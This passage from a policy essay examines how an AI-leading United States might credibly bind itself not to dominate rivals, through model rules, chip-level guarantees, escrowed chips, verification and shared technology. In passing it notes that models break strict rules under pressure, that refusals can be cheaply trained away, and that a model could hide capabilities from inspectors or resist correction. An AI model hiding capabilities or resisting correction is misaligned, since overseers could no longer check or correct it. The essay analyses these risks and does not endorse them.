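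A law that required a public vote before any first strike would reassure Beijing more, because the vote would give it warning. It would also remove the surprise that a disarming attack depends on, and that real military sacrifice would make the law much harder to pass. The president could more easily announce a no-first-strike policy, but a successor could withdraw it just as easily. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that China's recent nuclear build-up has made people doubt the promise. People would probably doubt American declarations about AI too.

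### Rules inside the models

AI companies write documents that define how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. A model that followed that rule would refuse to help plan the overthrow of a foreign government, even if an American general asked.

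The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 already forbids its models from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military or economic control. But it covers only the company's general-use models. Anthropic can write other rules for specialised models, including any military model, which would worry a rival most.

Patell and Guest think a sovereignty rule would have some value as a signal even if the government could easily remove it. They would make removal more awkward by requiring a public process for changing the rules, audits whenever someone lifted them, and tight limits on who could use an unrestricted model. These measures would slow down an official who tried to misuse the model, and would create a record of the attempt.

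For the rule to make domination impossible, models would have to follow it almost perfectly. *BMMS* (2026) tested several models under pressure on the strictest rules in their makers' documents. In one comparison, GPT-4o broke 41.5% of the strictest rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, and a newer OpenAI model broke 31.7%. Two models from other developers broke fewer, 22.0% and 23.2%, even though they had not been trained on that document.

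GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these tests are meant to be difficult, so the results do not measure how often today's best models break rules in ordinary use. They are more relevant to a government trying to get around a rule, because it would apply pressure too. It could also keep trying, and if a model wrongly helped in only 1% of independent attempts, the government would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

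The rule itself would be hard to write. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes earlier research in which models trained on the same document behaved differently, because the document contained contradictions or left difficult cases open. Sovereignty raises many such cases. If China blockaded Taiwan, an American commander might ask a model to disable radar stations on the Chinese coast. Washington would call this defence, while Beijing, which considers Taiwan part of China, would call it an attack on Chinese territory. Each government would want the model to apply that government's definition of an attack.

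Even a clear and reliable rule would do little to restrain the model's owner. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the weights can cheaply train a model to stop refusing. The American government could demand the weights from a company or contract the company to do the retraining. The government might not even need to break the rule. A model that refused to design weapons could still invent better batteries, materials and navigation systems, which engineers could build into weapons without its help.

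AI systems also help to develop their successors, so a model that respected sovereignty might help to build one that did not. Patell and Guest therefore consider a rule that each model may assist only with successors that keep the same guarantee. Even if each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the guarantee intact, the chance that it survived ten generations would be only about 60%.

A guarantee that did survive would create a different danger, because a model that protected its rules from change would be harder for developers to correct if its goals turned out to be wrong. The same technique could also lock in bad rules indefinitely. A leader that cared about the safety of its own AI would have good reasons not to use it, whatever it thought about China.

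### Limits in hardware, and collateral

Limits on chips and weapons would be harder to remove than a written commitment. The United States could also arrange to lose some of its property automatically if it attacked a rival.

| Measure | What the leader gives up | Who could check | How the leader could escape | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Free use of its own AI chips | Foreign engineers who examine the chips and their code | Use older chips, or make new ones in secret | Some chips have basic security features; the full system does not exist |
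| Chips held abroad | Physical control of part of its computing power | The host country | Take the chips back, or replace them | Foreign data centres exist, but not as collateral for a promise of restraint |
| Defence-only weapons | The ability to attack with those weapons | Inspectors who can examine the designs | Keep ordinary weapons, or fake an attack on itself | Speculative |
| Automatic penalties | Assets that it would lose after a first strike | Whoever runs the sensors | Block the sensors, or build assets outside the system | Legal versions exist; technical ones are speculative |

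**Hardware guarantees.** James Petrie and colleagues described flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in a 2025 paper. Each AI chip would have a second processor to monitor its work and a sealed casing to protect both from tampering. The second processor could, for example, limit the size of a training run or require a model to pass certain tests before it ran. Its code would be public, and governments could update the rules as AI changed. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may need several more years of development.

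Monitoring built into chips would be better suited to limiting the leader's computing power than to limiting what its AI could do. A chip can count calculations, but it is much harder to use one to detect whether a model learning chemistry will later help design a weapon. China would also have to trust the hardware, which would probably come from American companies. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, so Beijing would probably want to inspect the factory as well as the code.

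**Chips as collateral.** Patell and Guest also consider escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable until the leader has kept its promise. Money works badly, because the leader could attack the day after getting it back. But chips could stay abroad indefinitely while American companies used them over the internet. If the United States attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy them.

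Suppose Switzerland held 30% of America's AI chips and could destroy them if the United States attacked China. Losing the chips might be too small a penalty, because a country with very powerful AI might soon be able to replace them. The United States might also try to seize them. But the Swiss could destroy the chips as soon as they noticed an attack on China, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once, which would be harder. Swiss officials would still have to be willing to punish the strongest state in history within minutes.

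The choice of host affects who is reassured. An ally would gladly hold the chips, but China might doubt that the ally would ever use them against Washington. If the chips were in China, Beijing could punish Washington itself, but Chinese engineers would have physical access to machines running the most valuable American models. A neutral host would avoid the worst of both problems, though spies could target it too.

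**Defence-only weapons.** An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1987. The nearest thing in use is the electronic lock on a nuclear weapon, which stops an officer from firing it without authorisation but does not restrain the government that holds the codes. An active shield would have to detect attacks independently, even though its owner would have reason to feed it false evidence of an attack and an enemy would have reason to hide a real one.

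A geographical limit would be simpler. A missile that shut itself down over Chinese territory would need to track only its own position. The United States would still have to fit such limits to enough of its arsenal to matter, and prove that it was not building unrestricted replacements.

Defensive weapons can also make an attack safer for the attacker. If the United States destroyed most of China's missiles in a first strike, a shield that intercepted the remaining missiles would protect the United States from retaliation. Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. An active shield would therefore reassure the allies it protects much more than it would reassure China.

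**Automatic penalties.** Patell and Guest's last proposal is a system that would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. For instance, the system might cut the power to military data centres. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty needed governments to carry it out.

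A switch that needed no government would avoid that problem but create other dangers. If it had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 26%. An enemy could also try to trigger a false alarm, then attack while American systems were down. Patell and Guest suggest that Beijing may already have a manual version, because the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon has broken into American infrastructure networks. The United States is trying to remove those hackers, which suggests it would oppose a formal request to install such a switch.

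### Proving that nothing is hidden

A secret data centre full of ordinary chips would defeat most of these measures, because the leader could train an unrestricted model there. The leader therefore has to prove both that its known AI systems cannot or will not help it dominate others and that it has no other highly capable systems. Patell and Guest, who take these two requirements from a 2025 review by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, consider both very difficult to verify.

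To check a system they knew about, inspectors would need to test it thoroughly, and a clever model or a dishonest developer might hide what it could do. They would also need to inspect more than once to confirm that the government was using the model they had tested, since a little retraining could remove its refusals a week after an inspection.

Proving that no secret system exists is harder, because inspectors have to search for something without knowing where it is. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this for superintelligence, because they argue that a project to build it would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the wider economy, and that inspections have worked in the past under those conditions. Their argument is strongest for an enormous, separate government programme, and weaker if a company trains its most dangerous model in the same buildings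 that run its chatbot, which is much closer to how the industry works today.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and satellites can see them. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so a monitoring body could count the chips as they left the factory and then check where they went. But it would have to count very accurately. If a country had ten million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, 100,000 would be missing, which is about as many as Elon Musk's company xAI had in its Memphis data centre when it opened in 2024. As developers learn to train models with less computing power, a smaller number of missing chips would become dangerous.

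### Inspection without giving away secrets

The leader has good reasons to keep inspectors out. They could take home the ideas in its training code, or distil its models while testing them. A map of every data centre would help a rival plan sabotage. The Soviet Union had similar fears about the Baruch Plan's inspectors, but with AI the leader would be the one inspected, and it would have to reveal part of its advantage to prove that it would not abuse the rest.

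Arms control offers a partial answer. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the designs, so they learned very little beyond the number the treaty limited. Inspectors could likewise get a yes or no answer to a narrow question about AI, such as whether a training run stayed below an agreed size.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this. During training, the chips would regularly record a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. Inspectors would later choose stretches of the training at random, and the developer would have to show that its declared code and data produced the recorded fingerprints. It could do this on sealed computers that both sides had examined. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches,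 inspectors who checked 60 at random would catch it about 95% of the time.

The method could show that a training run was declared honestly without showing a rival how to repeat it. Both governments would still have to trust the sealed computers, and the method would not reveal undeclared data centres.

Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several independent checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They describe security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. The human methods need less new technology and may be the best way to find a secret project, because a large one would employ hundreds of people who knew about it. The United States would have to let those people report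 it to a body that included China, and under current law they could go to prison for doing so.

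## Is a democracy's promise of restraint believable?

Until inspectors can reliably check an AI leader's promise, other states will have to judge it largely by the government that made it. Ikenberry argues that a democracy can be believed because it is open and its commitments are hard to reverse. The opposition has its own motive to expose a government that cheats, and a president who wants to drop a commitment may have to win over legislators, judges and officials. Ikenberry calls this resistance to sudden change "policy viscosity".

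But democracies replace their leaders on a schedule, and a new president has often campaigned against what the last one agreed to. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argue in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that majorities shift so often that a promise may have few supporters left by the time it has to be kept. If they are right, the type shift that would worry an AI leader's rival is a normal part of democratic politics.

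### Do democracies keep their agreements?

Most of the research concerns military alliances, because a war shows fairly clearly whether an ally kept its word. The results depend heavily on how researchers count. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that allies had honoured their commitments only 27% of the time when war came. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell (2000) used the texts of alliances from 1816 to 1944 to record what each ally had promised. A state that had promised only neutrality, for instance, kept its word by staying out of the war. By this count, allies honoured 74.5% of their commitments.

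In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to violate an alliance. Major powers were more likely to do so, as were states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed. The United States is both a democracy and a major power, so her results give other states reasons both to trust and to doubt its promises. Gaining AI preponderance after signing would also be an enormous change in its power.

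Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely than other states to join in when an ally went to war. This could be true even if democracies keep their promises, because they may promise less to begin with.

A 2009 study by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel bears more directly on elections. They followed alliances from 1919 to 1989 and recorded when a new leader drew support from different social groups than the previous leader had, as when a labour party replaces a conservative one. Such a change made autocracies more likely to break an alliance but had no clear effect in democracies, which is what Ikenberry would expect.

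Beth Simmons's work on monetary agreements suggests that the rule of law may matter more than elections in whether governments keep their promises. She studied governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade. Those with a strong rule of law kept the promise more often, but competitive elections alone did not help.

None of these studies tested a promise to leave a weaker rival alone. Voters have less reason to enforce that kind of promise than a promise to an ally.

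### Agreements the United States has left

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences from 1972, is the closest American precedent for a promise of restraint to a rival. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2, and six presidents stayed in it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal. Thirty-two House members sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

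The treaty lasted 30 years, which is a good record for an arms agreement. But the United States left when Russia was too weak to impose much of a penalty. The day after the treaty ended, Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons meant to get past missile defences, and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

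President Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a political commitment, without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Before the talks ended, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Iran still accepted the deal, removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. President Donald Trump withdrew anyway in May 2018, and in June 2025 he ordered strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

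American openness worked in this case, since the senators accurately told Iran how weak the promise was. Such a warning helps a state decide whether to sign, but it does little to help a state that has already given something up.

On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations system. They included the UN climate convention, the scientific panel that advises governments on climate change, the UN Population Fund, UN Women and the International Law Commission. The order also covered the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments report their weapons imports and exports, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. The United States left the World Health Organization the same month, under an order from a year earlier.

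The count of 66 bodies overstates the change, just as Dean Rusk's count of 4,300 treaties overstated how constrained the United States was. One of the 66 studies the lead and zinc market, and the order did not cover NATO, the IMF or the Security Council. But one president's signature was enough to start the process of leaving the climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

The United States can leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not mention leaving one. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own since then.

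### The model ban of June 2026

Access to American AI has proved even easier to reverse. On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic released its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive them. The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the rule applied to foreigners inside the United States and even to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

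The order alarmed allies. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to the German broadcaster DW. At that week's G7 summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. The European Commission objected to Europeans losing access because of their nationality (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

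Politicians who usually oppose one another called for AI sovereignty. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists the French centrist Gabriel Attal alongside Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, of the French and Dutch far right. The Decoder reports that some European experts wanted huge joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

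Security teams had a more immediate worry about losing the tools they used for defence. Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to Mythos Preview so that they could look for weaknesses in their systems, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). In an open letter, more than 170 technology executives warned that the new curbs would take the best tools away from defenders while China's abilities advanced.

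Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the requirement in a letter dated June 30, and access returned on July 1. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic had added safeguards (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*), but Fox Business reported that it was not clear which changes had satisfied officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

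The ban broke no treaty, and the security concern behind it may have been sound. But one department imposed it by letter and lifted it 18 days later with another. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, in Just Security, noted that the government had not published the first letter. A hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable 5 would have had no warning and nobody to appeal to. The openness Ikenberry describes did help in one way, because Anthropic told the public about the order the same day.

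### Who learned about the broken cryptography

Some of the cryptography in use on the internet has mathematical flaws, which Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered independently during tests of models they had not yet released. A state that learned of such a flaw before other countries did might be able to read their secrets. In December the government and the companies had to decide how much to tell other countries about the discovery.

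Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first. In their joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to those standards faster.

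Britain learned more than the public did. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use, but would not identify the algorithms. He said questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". Britain belongs to a small intelligence-sharing group of English-speaking countries, so its treatment is weak evidence of what Indonesia or Kenya could expect.

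Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, because publishing them would help criminals. The public warning was also a real concession, because China can use it to protect its own networks. The NSA has not always been so forthcoming. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company in 2017.

However, the warning is a weak signal of restraint. American banks and agencies use the same algorithms, so even a government that wanted to spy on everyone would have reason to fix them. And without the dates, a Chinese official cannot tell how long Washington had the knowledge to itself or what it did in the meantime.

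### Binding the companies too

Private companies made these discoveries and own the leading models. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Amazon invested $100 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, Google $85 billion and Meta $72 billion, sums far larger than most states' national security budgets. An American promise to China would also have to prevent these companies from attacking China or selling the means to someone who would.

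Space law offers one way to close this gap. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for its companies' activities in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. A treaty on AI could contain the same rule, but the United States would need domestic law to carry it out.

So far the United States has relied mostly on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

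The accord has had some use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that during the cryptography scare, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies that they had committed to act in the interest of Americans "and the world". In the same statement, he said the administration was dedicated to ensuring American leadership. A foreign government might well fear that leadership, and could not enforce the companies' commitment.

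Some companies have made commitments abroad that their own government has not. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The call's text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call was too weak.

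Signing such documents is poor evidence of restraint. In February 2025, China signed an earlier declaration in Paris that the United States and Britain refused to sign, as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The declaration pledged an "open" and "inclusive" approach to AI, which committed China to very little.

A company can sometimes restrain its government. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March. The refusal could somewhat reassure foreign governments, but the US government's response showed how much pressure a company might face for refusing. Anthropic's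 limit on surveillance also covered only Americans.

### If AI weakens the checks at home

Ikenberry's argument depends on the United States still being a working democracy when it has to keep its promise. Katzke and Futerman doubt that it would be if it built superintelligence. A system that gave a country a decisive advantage over other armies would also give the few people who controlled it, whether in a company or in the national security services, a decisive advantage over everyone else in that country. This would make a coup much easier for them. A race would increase the danger, because developers would work quickly and in secret, without the public having a say.

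Katzke and Futerman draw on a 2024 essay by Devanshu Singh and Daniel Deudney. Liberal democracy grew out of a republican tradition of limiting any one source of power, but superintelligence might be too powerful to limit. Singh and Deudney write that it would have the powers people "have traditionally ascribed to gods and God", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Deudney, who had earlier developed the idea of co-binding with Ikenberry, therefore doubts that a liberal state could contain this technology even at home.

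AI could weaken the checks on a president even without a coup. A president who orders an illegal attack today needs pilots, analysts, lawyers and technicians, and any of them can refuse or talk to a reporter. Suppose an operation needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 99%. If AI systems did most of the work and only 20 people knew, that chance would fall to about 10%. Congress, the courts and the voters would keep their formal powers, but they would usually find out too late to use them.

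This argument is strongest if a single secret project makes a sudden breakthrough. Today several competing companies hold the leading models, and none of them could easily overpower the government or the others. Competition makes them harder for Washington to bind, but it also spreads power among more people. If the government merged them into one project to make its promise to other states easier to enforce, it would remove some of the domestic checks that make the promise believable.

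### The case for believing it anyway

An American promise could still be quite credible if Congress wrote it into law, as China has seen with Taiwan. A few months after Carter announced the end of the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to provide the island with defensive weapons. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan told Beijing in a joint communiqué that he intended to reduce those sales gradually. The United States still sells weapons to Taiwan, and the act has remained in force under eight presidents. Beijing dislikes the result, but it has good reason to trust an act of Congress more than a president's statement.

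Congress has also started to make some treaties harder to leave. A law from December 2023 forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI agreement in the same way, though nobody has tested the NATO law in court.

In the earlier example, a rival could tolerate two presidential elections, each with a 10% risk of producing an aggressive government, but not a third. Suppose a law barred such aggression, and an aggressive president had a 60% chance of having a Congress willing to repeal it. The risk from each election would fall to 6%, and the total risk over three elections would be about 17%. That is still under the rival's limit of 20%, so the rival would wait. This assumes that the president would obey the law.

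Courts sometimes make presidents obey the law. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. In February 2026 it ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise Trump's sweeping tariffs, although he quickly imposed new ones under a different law. Judges are much more reluctant to intervene over treaties and the use of force. They are also slow. The first of those tariffs had been in effect for about a year when the court ruled, while an AI-enabled attack might be over within hours.

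The United States also tends to leave agreements openly. Bush announced that he was withdrawing from the missile treaty and waited the required six months, which gave Russia time to plan its response. An AI agreement with a two-year notice period would give a rival more time, provided that the leading state could not gain a decisive advantage within those two years.

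## Could shared technology persuade a rival to stop racing?

A notice period is useful to a rival only if the rival can still respond in time. The leader could keep the rival able to respond by sharing some of its technology, in return for the rival giving up the most dangerous AI research. The leader would be more certain of staying ahead, and the rival would get useful AI without inventing it. If the leader stopped sharing, the rival could go back to racing without having fallen further behind.

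*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) analyses this bargain with a mathematical model. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building bombs with it.

### The bargain in theory

In the model, a leader and a laggard each have a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries. The leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Each period has the same steps:

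1. Each side decides whether to pay for research, which may or may not produce a discovery.
2. Research may also cause an accident, which harms both sides whoever caused it.
3. Any discovery that goes beyond what both sides knew has some chance of reaching "transformative AI", a milestone whose position nobody knows in advance. The side that gets there first gains in every later period, the other side loses in every later period, and the race ends.
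4. If the race is still on, the side with more knowledge can give some of it to the other.

A discovery is worth twice as much to a side that has it alone, so the leader gives up half the benefit by sharing it.

Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, they race from then on. The agreement guarantees that the leader will reach the milestone first, while the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without doing research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments, and it has already tested whatever it hands over.

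### Why payments can fail

The leader could offer money instead. A single large payment would not work, because the laggard could take it and keep racing. Regular payments have a less obvious problem. The leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap grows.

Suppose a laggard ten discoveries behind would give up without being paid. The leader would then stop paying once its lead reached ten. A laggard nine behind would expect the payments to end with the leader's next discovery, so it would start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would foresee this and see no point in paying at nine either. The same reasoning applies at eight, seven and so on, until neither side would agree to the deal at all.

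Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the gap does not grow, so the laggard's threat to resume racing stays as strong as at the start. Stafford and Trager find that payments are most likely to fail when discoveries come quickly but the milestone is far off. When discoveries are slow, payments can last long enough to be worth accepting, and in some cases only payments work.

They also mention a third option, in which the leader lets the laggard use its AI systems over the internet without teaching it how they work. Such access resembles a payment. If a Chinese company rented an American model for five years and Washington then ended the arrangement, the company would have had five years of useful service but might know little more about building such a model than when it started.

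### How large a gap the bargain can survive

Under some conditions the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their worked example, a side that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the milestone. The leader would need 25 periods on average to reach the milestone and would hand over about nine discoveries along the way. Research lowers a side's payoff by 1 unit per period. Winning the race raises it by 1 unit in every later period, and losing lowers it by 4.

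Under these settings, each figure below is the sum of all future gains and losses, with later ones counting slightly less. The leader's figure is for the moment when the leader has just made a discovery and has to decide whether to share an older one.

| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
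| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | The deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |
| 4 | 12% | +7.8 | −1.2 | The leader stops sharing |

A laggard only one discovery behind has a better than one-in-three chance of winning, which is too high to give up in exchange for shared technology. A laggard three discoveries behind would gladly accept that deal, but by then the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

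The Goldilocks effect appears only if discoveries are frequent and each has only a small chance of being the milestone. Ordinary AI advances must also be moderately valuable. If they are worth too little, a distant laggard drops out without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no gap between leader and laggard suits both sides.

The last condition, which is more surprising, is that the stakes of the race must be high. If losing left a state worse off by 1 unit per period instead of 4, the leader in this example would never share, because it would have too little to fear from the laggard. If the loss were 40 units, the leader would share at much wider gaps, but the laggard would also be more reluctant to give up its chance of winning, so the deal would hold only at gaps of five or six. A rival that feared domination more would therefore have to be further behind before it agreed to stop.

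An overwhelming lead may thus destroy the bargain that would make the lead acceptable. Aschenbrenner wanted to make his offer to China once it was clear that the United States would win. In this model, that is when the leader has the least reason to keep its side of the deal, so an earlier offer would be more believable. The lead in the model is measured in discoveries, not months, so we can't use it to judge whether the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be too large.

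However, if accidents are harmful enough, the leader keeps sharing no matter how far ahead it is, because it wants to stop the laggard from experimenting. A leader that feared a Chinese AI accident as much as it feared Chinese power would still have a reason to share after it had effectively won.

### What the model leaves out

The agreement protects the laggard only until the leader reaches the milestone. After that, the laggard bears its loss in every period, and nothing in the agreement limits what the leader does. The laggard accepts these terms because it would probably have lost anyway and the shared discoveries are some compensation. If the milestone were a decisive strategic advantage that threatened the Communist Party's survival, the Party might consider nine earlier discoveries little compensation.

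The model also assumes that neither side can attack the other. Stafford and Trager suggest adding conflict and sabotage in later work. A laggard that could sabotage the leader's data centres would have an alternative to racing or accepting a poor deal. It would probably demand more, but the leader would also have a reason to keep sharing technology even when its lead was larger.

The results on cheating are more encouraging. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. This sometimes makes the deal impossible, but not when the milestone is distant or accidents are likely, because an accident would expose the secret laboratory. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares discoveries on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a leader that had made no discoveries for a while might run out of things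 to share, and the laggard could not tell whether the leader was unlucky or cheating. In each extension, only one side can hide what it is doing, and Stafford and Trager still expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

### What a leader could offer

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay about American policy, applies a similar idea to China. The United States would give competitors AI models built for narrow, mainly defensive purposes. In exchange, the competitors would credibly commit to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to undermine the American lead, for example by stealing model weights.

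The promise not to steal would protect the leader's profits and also help keep the laggard from racing. In the worked example, the theft of one discovery would cut the lead from two discoveries to one, and the laggard would then do better by racing. The promise would be hard to enforce because a theft might go unnoticed for months.

The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger. According to the essay, benefits alone probably wouldn't persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because the United States could later break the agreement. It therefore suggests small, reversible steps. China might halt its most advanced programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if Washington cheated. This would preserve the threat of restarting, which also supports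 the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model. But the essay does not solve the commitment problem for a leader close to a decisive advantage.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a Centre for the Governance of AI report, divides what a leader could share into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. These differ in how easily the leader could take them back and how much they would help a rival to race.

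| What the leader shares | Could the leader take it back? | Would it help a rival to race? |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and research results | No | Yes, directly |
| Model weights | No | Yes, because the rival could study and retrain the model |
| Chips delivered to the rival | Only with the rival's cooperation | Yes |
| Computing power or models over the internet | Yes | Somewhat, and less with close monitoring |
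| Money | Only future payments | Only if the rival spends it on AI |

The ways of sharing AI that are safest for the leader also bind it least. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to keep control, such as monitoring how recipients use a model, slowing it down, or offering one that is one to three generations old. If the leader is only several months ahead, a model that old might be no better than what Chinese laboratories already have. Even ordinary access would be a concession, though, since in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their chatbots.

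Money is harder to turn into a weapon, but governments have a poor record of sharing it. Of the 31 rich countries that Dennis and colleagues count, only five met the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. One proposal they discuss, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to share part of their profits, but only if those profits became enormous. Companies would give up little by making this promise early, but the size of the payment would give shareholders a strong reason to fight it later.

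Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States became extremely dominant in AI, it might offer competitors limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, a promise made that late may not be believable. But sharing too much too early is also risky, because a laggard that nearly catches up may decide to race after all. Similarly, in the model of accident risk in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

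Much of the work on benefit-sharing is about poorer countries rather than rivals. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines sharing AI's economic gains with transferring technology, training people to use it, and stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities. This could make an American lead more acceptable to countries such as Kenya or Indonesia. But Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared AI and then loses access to it could end up more vulnerable than before.

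### The nuclear bargain

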